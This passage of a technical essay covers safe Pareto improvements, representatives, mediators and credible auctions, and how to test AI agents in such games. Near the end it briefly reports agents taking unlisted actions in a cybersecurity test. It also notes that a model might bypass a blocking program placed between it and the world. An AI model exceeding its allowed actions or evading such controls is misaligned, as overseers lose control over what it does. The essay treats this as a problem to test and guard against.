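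If Alice expects the SPI to end with both robots on her project or both on Bob's, with equal probability, its expected value to her is 4. Giving the order is then better for her only if Bob is more than 80% likely to go along with it. Bob has no reason to resent the SPI, because it makes him better off.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is one that a player adds to her representative's goals so that threats and conflicts affect something she doesn't really care about. The false value of an unarmed clash serves this purpose. The earlier example of a threat to burn money applies the idea to extortion.

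Suppose Bob demands money from Alice's representative and threatens to spend 1 on advertisements that would cost Alice 10. If the representative pays, Alice loses 4 and Bob gains 4. Now suppose Alice makes her representative treat a threat to burn 1 as if burning that money would also cost her 10.

| | Representative pays | Representative refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob threatens to advertise** | −4, 4 | −10, −1 |
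| **Bob threatens to burn money** | −4, 4 | 0, −1 |

If the representative responds to both threats in the same way, Bob does equally well with either, and Alice does better if he threatens to burn money. But Bob still needs a reason to switch to that threat. Alice could make her representative slightly more willing to pay when Bob threatens to burn money, but that would make extortion more profitable. She would do better if Bob had his own reason to switch, such as the legal risk of attacking her in public.

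The representative must also take the harmless threat seriously. If it refuses more often because it knows that burning money won't hurt Alice, Bob will go back to advertisements. Telling the representative about the new goal is therefore not enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models can reliably adopt such a goal.

### Why neither side backs out

If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could raise an army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each country therefore tells its representative to play the new game if the other country has given the same instruction, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. A country that gives any other instruction faces an armed demand, and its best reply is to raise an army and yield, which gives it 0. Since every outcome of the new game is worth at least 0 to each country, neither gains by changing its instruction.

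Game theorists study such instructions in *program games*, where each player submits a computer program that reads the other programs and then chooses an action. A Nash equilibrium of this larger game is called a *program equilibrium*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1 instead of 3.

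Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that a program equilibrium can give players any payoffs they could reach by choosing or randomising independently, provided each player gets at least her *minimax* value. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her if she responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, so two programs could also make Alice always cooperate and Bob cooperate half the time, which gives her 1.5 and him 4.

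Oesterheld and Conitzer add one kind of instruction, which tells a representative to play a given game as well as it can. They prove that for any safe Pareto improvement (SPI), some program equilibrium leads to it if playing the original game would give each player at least her minimax value on average. If a player deviates, the others can punish her by holding her to that value. The SPI gives her at least as much as the original game would, so she has no reason to deviate.

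The condition fails if the commissions would always go to war, because the original Demand Game is then worth −3 to each country, less than the minimax value of 0. The conditional instructions above still work in that case, because the new game would give each country 1. For a player to keep to an SPI, it is enough that the new game itself is worth at least her minimax value.

Requiring identical programs is simple, but if the countries word the same instruction differently, each will treat the other as a deviator and they will go to war. A more flexible program would do its part if the other program does, but two such programs might keep running each other forever. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite several ways around this, some of which use mathematical proofs about the other program.

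The countries could also respond to a mismatch more mildly by letting the commissions play the original game. This would avoid automatically going to war over a difference in wording, but it would reward stubbornness. Bobbesia could order its commission to arm and demand the desert whatever happens, and Aliceland's commission would do better to yield if it saw this order.

### When each player sets goals alone

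Changing a representative's goals can hurt all the players if each of them does it independently. Economists call this practice *strategic delegation*. The classic papers, by John Vickers (1985) and by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), are about owners of competing firms who decide what to reward their managers for.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each owner can reward her manager for profit alone or for a mix of 70% profit and 30% revenue. The managers see each other's contracts and then choose how much to produce. Under the mixed contract, a manager acts as if a unit cost 28 instead of 40, so he produces more. The other manager expects this and produces less.

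| | Firm 2 rewards profit | Firm 2 rewards the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 rewards profit** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Firm 1 rewards the mixture** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

The owners' profits in the table form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each owner earns more by rewarding the mixture, whatever the other does, but if both do so, each earns 288 instead of 400. (The weights in the mixture are also an equilibrium if the owners can choose any weights.) Customers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 52, so a regulator might welcome this outcome. Conditional contracts would solve the owners' problem, because if each owner rewarded profit only as long as the other did, neither would gain by switching to the mixture.

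Amartya Sen in 1974 and Werner Raub in 1990 studied goals that give the players similar protection without conditional instructions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player tells her representative to prefer cooperating if the other representative cooperates, and defecting if it defects. For instance, the representative could value defecting against a cooperator at 2 instead of 5.

If both players do this, the pure equilibria are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both representatives prefer mutual cooperation. If only Alice does it, Bob's representative defects and so does hers, so she gets 1, the same as before. Neither player can therefore exploit the other's change of goals. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, Raub's analysis relies on knowing that the original game would end in mutual defection, whereas nobody knows how the Demand Game would end.

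So far the representatives have had no interests of their own. In *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, Roberson (2026) studies several principals who each design incentives for agents with private information. Whether one principal's incentives keep its agents honest can depend on what the other principals do. When it does, there may be no equilibrium.

In an example that Roberson takes from Roger Myerson, two principals have one agent each. Each agent is of type A or B with equal probability and reports a type to its principal, who then chooses A, B or C. The principal gets 6 for matching the agent's true type, 5 for choosing C and 0 for a mismatch. The agent gets 1 for a match and 0 for C. A mismatch gives the first agent 2 if the second principal chooses A or B, and gives the second agent 2 if the first principal chooses C. Otherwise, a mismatch gives the agent 1.

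An agent for whom a mismatch is worth 2 would lie to a principal who tried to match its report. This leads the principals in a circle:

1. If the second principal always chooses C, the first agent has no reason to lie, so the first principal matches its reports.
2. The second agent then has no reason to lie either, so the second principal starts matching too.
3. Now the first agent would lie, so the first principal has to switch to C.
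4. This gives the second agent a reason to lie, so the second principal goes back to C as well.

Roberson proves that, under broad conditions, an equilibrium exists if the principals tolerate agents who could gain slightly, on average, by deviating. With a tolerance of 0.05 in the example, the first principal matches the report half the time and the second 10% of the time, and both otherwise choose C. They earn 5.5 and 5.1 respectively. But as the tolerance shrinks to zero, the principals' choices approach a combination that isn't an equilibrium, because the first principal would want to deviate from it.

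### Disagreement over which improvement to adopt

Players who all want an SPI may still disagree about which one. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the Demand Game with a second kind of unarmed demand. If both countries make it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. Suppose this is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. The countries can then replace war with an outcome worth (1, 1) or (2, 0). Both replacements are SPIs, but Aliceland prefers the second and Bobbesia the first. If each insists on its favourite, they may end up playing the original game, with its risk of war.

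Oesterheld and Conitzer concede this difficulty. Their main reply is that a player can benefit without solving it. The player can accept any SPI that the other proposes, as long as that SPI can't be safely improved further. Even if Bobbesia accepts Aliceland's favourite SPI, it loses nothing in a clash, whereas it would have lost 3 in a war. A symmetric game may also have a symmetric SPI that serves as a focal point, as (1, 1) does here.

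An accommodating player will probably get the less favourable SPI every time if the other player knows how accommodating she is. But the two proposals differ only in what should replace war, so the result is the same under both when one commission would have yielded anyway.

Choosing between SPIs is sometimes harder because the players don't know which one they prefer. If one SPI mainly improves the outcome of a war and another mainly improves the other outcomes, a player must estimate how likely war is before comparing them.

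### Tougher demands

A more serious worry is that a safer clash will make the players bargain harder. The derivation of the SPI assumes that the same commissions would play either game. But if a country can replace its commission after agreeing to the new instructions, it has a reason to appoint a tougher one, because a clash no longer hurts it.

The next table shows what happens if the countries adjust their toughness fully to the true cost of a clash. They play the mixed equilibrium where there is one. In the last row there is none, because demanding strictly dominates yielding.

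| Each country's true payoff from a clash | How often each demands | How often they clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−3** | 25% | 6% | 0.75 |
| **−2** | 33% | 11% | 0.67 |
| **−1** | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| **1** | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Making clashes somewhat less harmful leaves both countries worse off, because they then clash much more often. The countries benefit only if a clash becomes worth more than 0.75 to each. The SPI in the Demand Game meets this condition, but an SPI that only reduced the damage of war would not. Tougher commissions are also dangerous if the agreement breaks down, because they will then fight real wars.

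The countries can avoid this by choosing their commissions before they discuss new instructions, or by making the agreement conditional on keeping the same commissions. People who use the same AI model and can't retrain it are in a similar position, although they may still be able to tell it to bargain harder.

### Players who maximise expected payoffs

A player who assigns probabilities to what the representatives will do has no reason to refuse an SPI if everyone's behaviour is otherwise fixed. But she may worry that being willing to accept one will weaken her bargaining position.

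*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when such players would adopt SPIs. Each player submits the program that maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs about the other's program, which may be wrong. In the main example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get 0. A player who thinks the other will probably give in will submit a program that insists on her preferred slot, and if both do this, the meeting doesn't happen.

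DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each player put her program inside a *renegotiation program*, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it acts as the original program would.
2. If so, it works out how the two original programs would play against each other.
3. If both renegotiation programs replace that outcome with the same Pareto improvement, they play the improvement. Otherwise, they play the original outcome.

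For instance, the assistants could switch to the third slot whenever they would otherwise have chosen different ones. Player 1 gets what she would have got anyway if the other program doesn't agree to the same improvement, and at least as much if it does. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player is willing to use some renegotiation program if she is certain that the other program won't punish her for it.

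This still requires both players to choose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that no other outcome in the overlap would improve on for everyone. The players have to agree on this rule, but they have no conflict of interest over it.

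Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, players are willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is *efficient* if no other is a strict Pareto improvement on it. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes give each player between 3 and 9, so each is guaranteed at least 3, whereas both get 0 if they both insist.

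A player would agree to this because her offer need not reward the other player for insisting. Suppose Alice insists, hoping for 9. She can add to her set all the outcomes that give Bob exactly 3 and herself at least 3. If Bob insists too, this offer gives him no more than he would have got by yielding. If he makes the mirror-image offer, the two sets overlap at (3, 3), which the players can reach by tossing a coin between both yielding and both insisting. An offer of 4 each, however, would give Bob more for insisting than for yielding.

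The theorem assumes that the other program responds to such an offer only by adding similar outcomes to its own set. This is doubtful if the players come to expect the offers. With (3, 3) guaranteed after a clash, Chicken becomes:

| | Bob yields | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 6, 6 | 3, 9 |
| **Alice insists** | 9, 3 | 3, 3 |

Insisting is now never worse than yielding for either player, and sometimes better. If both always insist, they get 3 each, less than the 4.5 each would average in the mixed equilibrium without any guarantee. Alice could make her offer only to programs that don't bargain harder because of it, but her program would then have to work out how Bob's program would have behaved without the offer.

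The guarantee also depends on how bad an efficient outcome can be. In the full Demand Game, an armed country facing an unarmed one gets 5 and its rival gets −5. This is efficient because no other outcome gives the armed country as much without being just as bad for its rival. The theorem therefore guarantees each country only −5, which is worse than war. In general, it rules out conflicts that are worse for a player than complete surrender, but not less harmful ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players can have beliefs under which they get no more than the guarantee.

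These results assume that the players know all the payoffs and that the programs can read each other perfectly. Commitments between governments or companies only partly meet these conditions.

### Representatives with the wrong goals

Changing a representative's goals works only if the representative pursues the new goals competently. A representative may also have goals that its player never intended. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study how much players can lose from either problem. In a *delegation game*, each player has one representative. Only the representatives act, and their payoffs may differ from the players'. Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each between 0 and 1.

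| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | How similar a representative's preferences are to its player's |
| **Individual capability** | How close a representative comes to its best possible reply to the others |
| **Collective alignment** | How similar the representatives' preferences are to those of the group as a whole |
| **Collective capability** | How far the representatives' cooperation closes the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best total |

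Individual alignment measures how closely the representative's payoffs match the player's after both are put on a common scale. In the version that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, it equals 1 − √((1 − *r*)/2), where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of payoffs across all outcomes. Identical preferences give 1, opposite preferences give 0, and uncorrelated preferences give about 0.29.

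By this measure, the commissions in the SPI for the Demand Game are badly aligned. Across the four unarmed outcomes, the correlation between a commission's payoffs and its country's is about 0.38, so alignment is only 0.44. Yet the countries lose nothing, because their payoffs add up to 2 in each of these outcomes. Perfectly aligned commissions in the original game can go to war, which gives the countries a total of −6. Low alignment is therefore a warning sign when nobody intended it, but it doesn't show that a player chose the wrong goal.

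The central theorem limits how far the players' average payoff can fall below the best possible average:

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ(1 − *IA*ᵢ) + *r*\*[(*w*₀ − *w*ε) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w*₀)] + *R*.

The first term is the possible loss from misaligned representatives. *IA*ᵢ is the alignment of representative *i*, *m*ᵢ is the strength of its player's preferences, *n* is the number of players, and *K* depends on how one measures distance between preferences. The square brackets contain the representatives' own losses. Their best average payoff is *w*\*, their average payoff in the worst equilibrium is *w*₀, and *w*ε is the worst they might get if they make mistakes of a given size. The difference *w*₀ − *w*ε is the possible loss from individual mistakes. The other term in the brackets is the loss from imperfect cooperation, where *CC* is collective capability. The factor *r*\* converts the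 representatives' payoffs into the players'.

The remainder *R* arises when this conversion differs between players. Suppose every representative shares its player's preferences, but one uses units a third as large, which triples its payoffs. If the representatives maximise their own total payoff, they will favour that representative's player, just as the utilitarian principal favoured Player 1 once her payoffs were tripled. Perfect alignment and capability therefore guarantee that the outcome is efficient for the players, but not that it gives them the highest total payoff.

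A separate bound, which depends on collective alignment, limits the gap between the best possible average payoff and what the players would get on average if they could all have their favourite outcome at once. In Chicken, these values are 6 and 9. Better representatives can't close this gap, because it comes from a conflict between the players themselves.

Sourbut and colleagues also prove that controlling each representative well doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the players. In some games, the only equilibrium between perfectly aligned and individually capable representatives loses almost everything that the players could have gained. In others, perfect play gives every player her favourite outcome, but arbitrarily small mistakes can bring the average close to the worst possible.

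Sourbut and colleagues then tested the measures on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, using 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The players' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. In games with up to 1,000 outcomes, the relationships were similar but the bounds were less precise. Random games may be a poor guide to negotiations, where conflicts of interest follow a pattern.

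A second experiment estimated the four measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge how well representatives did, an observer has to know what else they could have achieved, and capable representatives may never reach the worse outcomes that would show this. The observer also has to see them act both alone and together, since a representative that does well alone may still cooperate badly. A country could therefore learn fairly quickly whether its commission shares its preferences, but would find it much harder to learn whether two such commissions can avoid a war.

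## Making the chosen game binding

Suppose an auctioneer announces a second-price auction for a painting. Alice bids $10 and Bob bids $5, so Alice should win and pay $5. But Alice can't see Bob's bid. As *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) points out, the auctioneer can pose as another buyer, bid $9 and charge her $9. If Alice expects this, she is in effect in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, and she should bid less than the painting is worth to her. The bidders then play a different game from the one announced, so any comparison that favoured the announced game no longer applies.

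### Cheating that no bidder can detect

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. They call a deviation from the rules *safe* if everything that any bidder might observe has an *innocent explanation*, meaning that she could have observed the same thing in an honest auction with different rivals. A mechanism is *credible* if no safe deviation is better for the auctioneer than following the rules.

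Second-price auctions are not credible. In Akbarpour and Li's example, a bidder offers $100, wins and has to pay $99. She can't show that the auctioneer cheated, because somebody else may really have bid $99. They also quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

First-price auctions are credible because the price depends only on the winner's own bid, which she knows. But bidders have to guess how far below their value they can safely bid. In an ascending auction, a bidder can stay in until the price reaches her value, whatever the others do. The auctioneer could still invent rival bids, but would risk losing the sale because it doesn't know when the last real bidder will leave.

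For example, suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10 and the painting is worth nothing to the seller. The best reserve price is then $5. If only one bidder remains when the price reaches $6, the auctioneer can sell for $6. If the auctioneer instead invents a rival to push the price to $7, the last bidder stays with probability 3/4, so expected revenue falls to $5.25. With sealed second-price bids, the auctioneer would have seen the highest bid and could have invented a rival bid just below it.

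| Revenue-maximising auction | Each bidder acts only once | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-price** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Second-price** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Ascending** | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction has all three properties. The result assumes that the bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, and that only the winner pays.

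The problem disappears if all bidders announce their bids publicly at the same moment. Alternatively, each bidder can first publish a cryptographic code that fixes her bid without revealing it, and everyone reveals their bids later. An auctioneer who poses as a buyer then has to choose the false bid before seeing the real ones. However, an auctioneer who relays all the messages can tell different bidders different things. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* therefore studies auctions in which any bidder can send a message that all the others see.

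Public messages don't rule out private deals. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) notes that bidders may be unable to tell whether the seller contacted one of them beforehand. It calls an auction *strongly credible* if it also prevents the seller and a single bidder from both gaining from an undetectable deal.

The same difficulty affects the coin toss that would give Alice and Bob 6 each in Chicken. If the principal is Alice's friend and tosses the coin in private, it can always announce that Alice won. Bob could not detect this from a single toss, although a fair coin would give Alice ten wins in a row only about once in a thousand times.

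### Giving up actions

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that other players or an outside observer can check by watching what happens. They call these *ex post verifiable* commitments, and argue that outsiders can hardly enforce any other kind. For example, a court can establish whether Aliceland raised an army, but not whether its commission valued an unarmed clash at −3. Ex post verifiable commitments also let the players play the game themselves, without representatives.

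The simplest one is *disarmament*, a promise not to take certain actions. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob can limit the damage by insisting on a simple contract, which is less flexible. Loopholes help Alice whatever Bob does, so Bob expects them and insists on a simple contract. That leaves the following game.

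| | Bob: low | Bob: medium | Bob: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: low** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Alice: medium** | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice: high** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist on a simple contract. With a complicated contract and no loopholes, every payoff in the table is 1 higher. By Assumption 2, Alice and Bob would make the same demands as before, so both gain.

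With the published payoffs, however, Bob is indifferent between the two kinds of contract once Alice has made her promise. If he insists on a simple one, Alice gets 1 less than she would have got with loopholes. The promise is therefore an SPI only if Bob at least slightly prefers the complicated contract.

Alice must also have a reason to keep her word. Once Bob has accepted a complicated contract, she can gain between 1 and 3 by adding loopholes, depending on what she and Bob demand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine that she makes the promise in front of the couple's friends, who would condemn her for breaking it. But if they would notice the loopholes only half the time, their condemnation must lower her payoff by more than 6 to deter her in every case.

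Checking whether a proposed disarmament is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this, though most researchers doubt that it is NP-hard. Deciding whether any such disarmament exists is NP-complete, even if only one player gives up actions. If the players can give up at most a small, fixed number of actions, they can check every possibility, so the search is no harder than checking one proposal.

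### The Seaway Dispute

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the full seaway or only the disputed part, and can assert its claim by sending the navy or by making an announcement. A country that claims the full seaway when the other claims only part of it provokes international outrage and gets a payoff of −10.

| | Full, announce | Full, navy | Part, announce | Part, navy |
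|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full, announce** | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Full, navy** | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Part, announce** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Part, navy** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Announcing a partial claim strictly dominates both ways of claiming everything. This leaves the game in the bottom right corner, a version of Chicken in which two navies lead to war. If each country expects to get 5 from this game, they can't agree on a fixed outcome, because no outcome or lottery gives both more than 3.5.

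The countries can instead agree to play a *token game*. Each secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their papers at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but the countries have promised a particular response to each combination.

| Papers | What the countries then do | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both "announce"** | 20%: both announce partial claims. 80%: both claim everything, and a fair coin decides which one sends its navy | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
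| **Only Country 1 "navy"** | Both claim everything. Country 1 sends its navy with probability 2/3, otherwise Country 2 does | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only Country 2 "navy"** | The same with the countries reversed | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both "navy"** | 50%: both announce partial claims. 50%: both send their navies to claim part | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6*v* + 2, where *v* is the original payoff, so every payoff moves 40% of the way towards 5. The token game is therefore isomorphic to the bottom right corner, and by Assumption 2 a country that would have sent its navy writes "navy". No outcome gets worse for either country, and each gets better for at least one.

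The workshop version of May 2025 gives each country −5.5 when both choose the navy, while the version published at the AAAI conference gives −4. Only the published figure fits the formula, since 0.6 × (−10) + 2 = −4, although the countries could produce −5.5 by going to war five times out of eight. The difference could change how the countries play. In the original dispute, a country should send its navy if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is below 3/13, or about 23%. The threshold is the same in the token game with −4, but it falls to about 19% with −5.5. With the lower threshold, a country that would have sent its navy and got 5 might write "announce" instead and get only 3.2.

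To check that both countries keep the agreement, an observer must see the papers, the result of the random draw and the final actions. The countries can create a fair draw together if each secretly writes 0 or 1 and they count a match as heads. If at least one country picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result. They can use the same sealed codes as the bidders above, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

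The agreement may require a country to announce a full claim while its rival sends the navy, for a payoff of −1. The country would get 10 by claiming only part, so the penalty for breaking the agreement must exceed 11.

If the draw calls for war, both countries would rather cancel it, announce partial claims and get 2 each. But if they expect to cancel every war, writing "navy" is never worse than writing "announce", and sometimes better. If both then always write "navy", each gets 2, and a country that would have got 5 is worse off. The countries therefore need a third party willing to hold them to a war that neither wants, not just a contract that they can cancel together.

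Players can find out in polynomial time whether a token game with lotteries would be an SPI. In two-player games without dominated actions, such a token game exists whenever every outcome has a strict Pareto improvement. The Seaway Dispute meets the corresponding condition because of the full claims, which neither country would make on its own. When only one country sends its navy, full claims are worth 7 in total and partial claims only 5. The countries use the extra 2 to compensate the loser. If each token outcome must stand for one outcome instead of a lottery, the search still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

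### Acting on a revealed default

Players who can prove what they would otherwise have done don't need a token game. In the Seaway Dispute, the countries could reveal their plans and agree to carry them out unless both involve the navy. In that case, both would announce partial claims instead, which raises their payoffs from −10 to 2. Every other outcome stays the same.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when all players can do this, an SPI exists whenever some outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions has a strict Pareto improvement. Players can check in polynomial time whether such an outcome exists. The result doesn't require Assumption 2, because the original plans and the agreement together determine the outcome.

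If only one player can reveal her plan, finding an SPI is NP-hard, but some cases are simple. In the earlier example about theft and two projects, Alice's robot could promise not to steal and to work on whichever project it would have chosen in the original game. Bob's robot could then safely give it free access. The result is the same as when Alice changed her robot's goals.

The hard part is proving what a player would have done in the original game. A country has an incentive to say it would have sent its navy, whether or not that is true, since a clash no longer leads to war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest cases in which someone else determines the plan, such as when a player has publicly decided to copy a well-known figure or to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. If a player is a program, the other players could run a copy of it on the original game. They would have to be sure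 that the copy had no information about the agreement, because otherwise it could choose a tougher plan.

### Mediators

A mediator gives more control over play than a promise does, because agents who sign up hand over their moves. Monderer and Tennenholtz analysed such mediators in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the mediator from the first section, which cooperates only if both players hand over their moves.

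| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice hands over** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Handing over weakly dominates defecting for Alice, because it gives her the same payoff if Bob cooperates or defects, and 3 instead of 1 if he also hands over. We need only Assumption 1 to show that this game is an SPI on the original. Both players would have got 1 in the original, and neither can get less than 1 in this game once we remove cooperating, which defecting strictly dominates.

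Adding a mediator isn't a strict safe Pareto improvement (SPI) because both players may still defect. The principal can fix this by promising a small payment to any player who hands their move to the mediator when the other player doesn't. Handing over the move then strictly dominates the other two actions, so both players do it and the principal pays nothing. Without a mediator, securing mutual cooperation cost the principal 4.

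A mediator can also help in Chicken. Suppose that if both players hand over their moves, it tosses a coin to decide who insists, and if only one does, it insists on that player's behalf. If Alice planned to insist, she loses nothing by handing over her move. She still gets 9 if Bob yields, and she gets 6 instead of 0 if he also hands over. This avoids one obstacle to a mutual agreement, which is that a player who signs gives up the chance of 9. But it isn't an SPI, because a player who would have won 9 may now get 6. The old equilibria also remain, because if one player insists while the other yields, neither gains by handing over instead.

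In complicated games, a principal may not know what the mediator should do. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained the mediator and the agents together. When the mediator tried only to maximise the total reward, agents sometimes refused to sign up because it didn't serve their interests or they could exploit those who had signed up. The researchers solved this by adding constraints that make signing up worthwhile for each agent. The mediator could also achieve more when agents had to sign up for several steps at a time.

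Tewolde and colleagues let language models propose mediators and contracts and then vote on the proposals. They measured how much of the gap between universal defection and universal cooperation each mechanism closed. The reputation mechanisms gave each player a new partner every round and a record of that partner's past behaviour.

| Arrangement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 7% |
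| **Reputation with changing partners** | 23% or 32%, depending on the record |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% |
| **Mediator** | 70% |
| **Contract with payments** | 80% |

In the experiments with mediators and contracts, the game itself carried out the winning proposal. The last two figures therefore describe how agents behave when enforcement is certain, which it often isn't elsewhere.

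### What each device requires

| Device | What others must be able to see | Public randomness | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credible auction** | Each bidder sees only her own part | No | The auctioneer's own interest |
| **Giving up actions** | The actions taken | No | Contract, reputation or removal of the means to act |
| **Token game** | The tokens and the actions taken | Yes, if it uses lotteries | Contract or reputation |
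| **Acting on a default** | The original plan and the actions taken | Only for lotteries | Contract or reputation, plus proof of the plan |
| **Mediator** | Its plan | Only for lotteries | Its control over the moves |
| **New goals for a representative** | How the representative makes decisions | No | Readable code or similar access |

Reputation can enforce cooperation without a court, but only if the players may interact again. Suppose a player who defects once in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 throughout. Cooperating is better for her if the probability of another round is always above one half. Reputation fails to deter her if she can return under a new name, because she can then get 5 from each partner who trusts newcomers.

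Partners must also reward good behaviour. In the reputation experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the language models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history, so a good record brought little benefit.

### What is available for AI agents

Contracts and reputation both require others to know whose agent they are dealing with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a unique identifier for each running copy of an agent, and *identity binding*, which would link an agent's actions to a person or company. Existing access tokens do some of this, but each works for only one service, and they can't link an agent's behaviour across services or connect a sub-agent with the agent that created it.

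Knowing who is behind an agent doesn't settle who is liable for it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act classifies risks but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate, as it does when it breaks a promise that its user made in good faith. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that current technical proposals help to identify the responsible person and to show what the agent had permission to do. They help with enforcement mainly through technical tools, such as incident reports and ways to reverse an agent's actions.

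Giving up actions is probably the easiest device to use now. A company can withhold a tool from its agent, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests certificates that list the tools an agent can access. Other parties would still have to consider whether the agent could do the same thing another way, and whether to trust the certifier. The paper cites TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. In one study, websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it.

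Mediators are also feasible on a platform that already carries out its agents' moves, such as a marketplace that executes every trade. Joint coin tosses and sealed codes use cryptographic methods from the 1980s, so a token game between two companies' agents depends less on new technology than on whether someone will enforce the result.

New goals are harder to verify. Another party can read a short program that cooperates with identical copies of itself, but the code of a language model reveals little about how the model will act. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes providing meaningful guarantees about a system's general behaviour as an open research problem. A company could instead put a simple program between the model and the outside world, such as one that blocks every attempt to refuse to yield in Chicken. Others could read that program without understanding the model, but they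 would also need proof that the model can't bypass it.

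## Testing how the actual agents play

A binding agreement fixes which game the agents play, but not how they play it. The comparisons based on Assumptions 1 to 4 hold only if agents respond to a change in the game as the assumptions predict. With AI systems, the principal can test whether they do before choosing a game.

### Turning the assumptions into tests

Each test changes something that shouldn't affect play and then looks for a difference.

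| Change to the game | Prediction | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Rename the actions or list them in another order** | Agents choose the same actions under their new names | Assumption 2 |
| **Multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number or add a constant** | Agents choose as before | Assumption 2 |
| **Tell a different story with the same payoffs** | Agents choose as before | Assumption 2, if the description leaves out context |
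| **Add a strictly dominated action** | Nobody plays it, and agents otherwise choose as before | Assumption 1 |

In Chicken, for example, the principal could label the actions A and B and then swap the labels, offer the bonus game, or let Alice choose whether to pay a forfeit.

It also needs games in which play *should* change, because an agent that always yields passes all four tests. *Instrumenting Failure*, a 2026 study of language models in games with hidden information, traces one model's perfect score on the use of information to a single repeated action that happened to suit the test. The principal can catch an agent that always yields by making yielding strictly dominated and checking whether it stops.

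Agents may also take actions that the designer did not list. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents did this in a cybersecurity test. When this happens, conclusions drawn from the listed game are no longer valid.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the same agents play both games in each trial, and a violation is a pair of outcomes that the assumed correspondence forbids. If the true violation rate is *e*, the probability of seeing no violation in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%, so 300 trials without a violation put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* trials without a violation is roughly 3/*n*. One violation in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

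Whether 1% is low enough depends on the stakes. If the new game gains the principal *g* when the correspondence holds and costs it *L* when the correspondence fails, switching pays on average if

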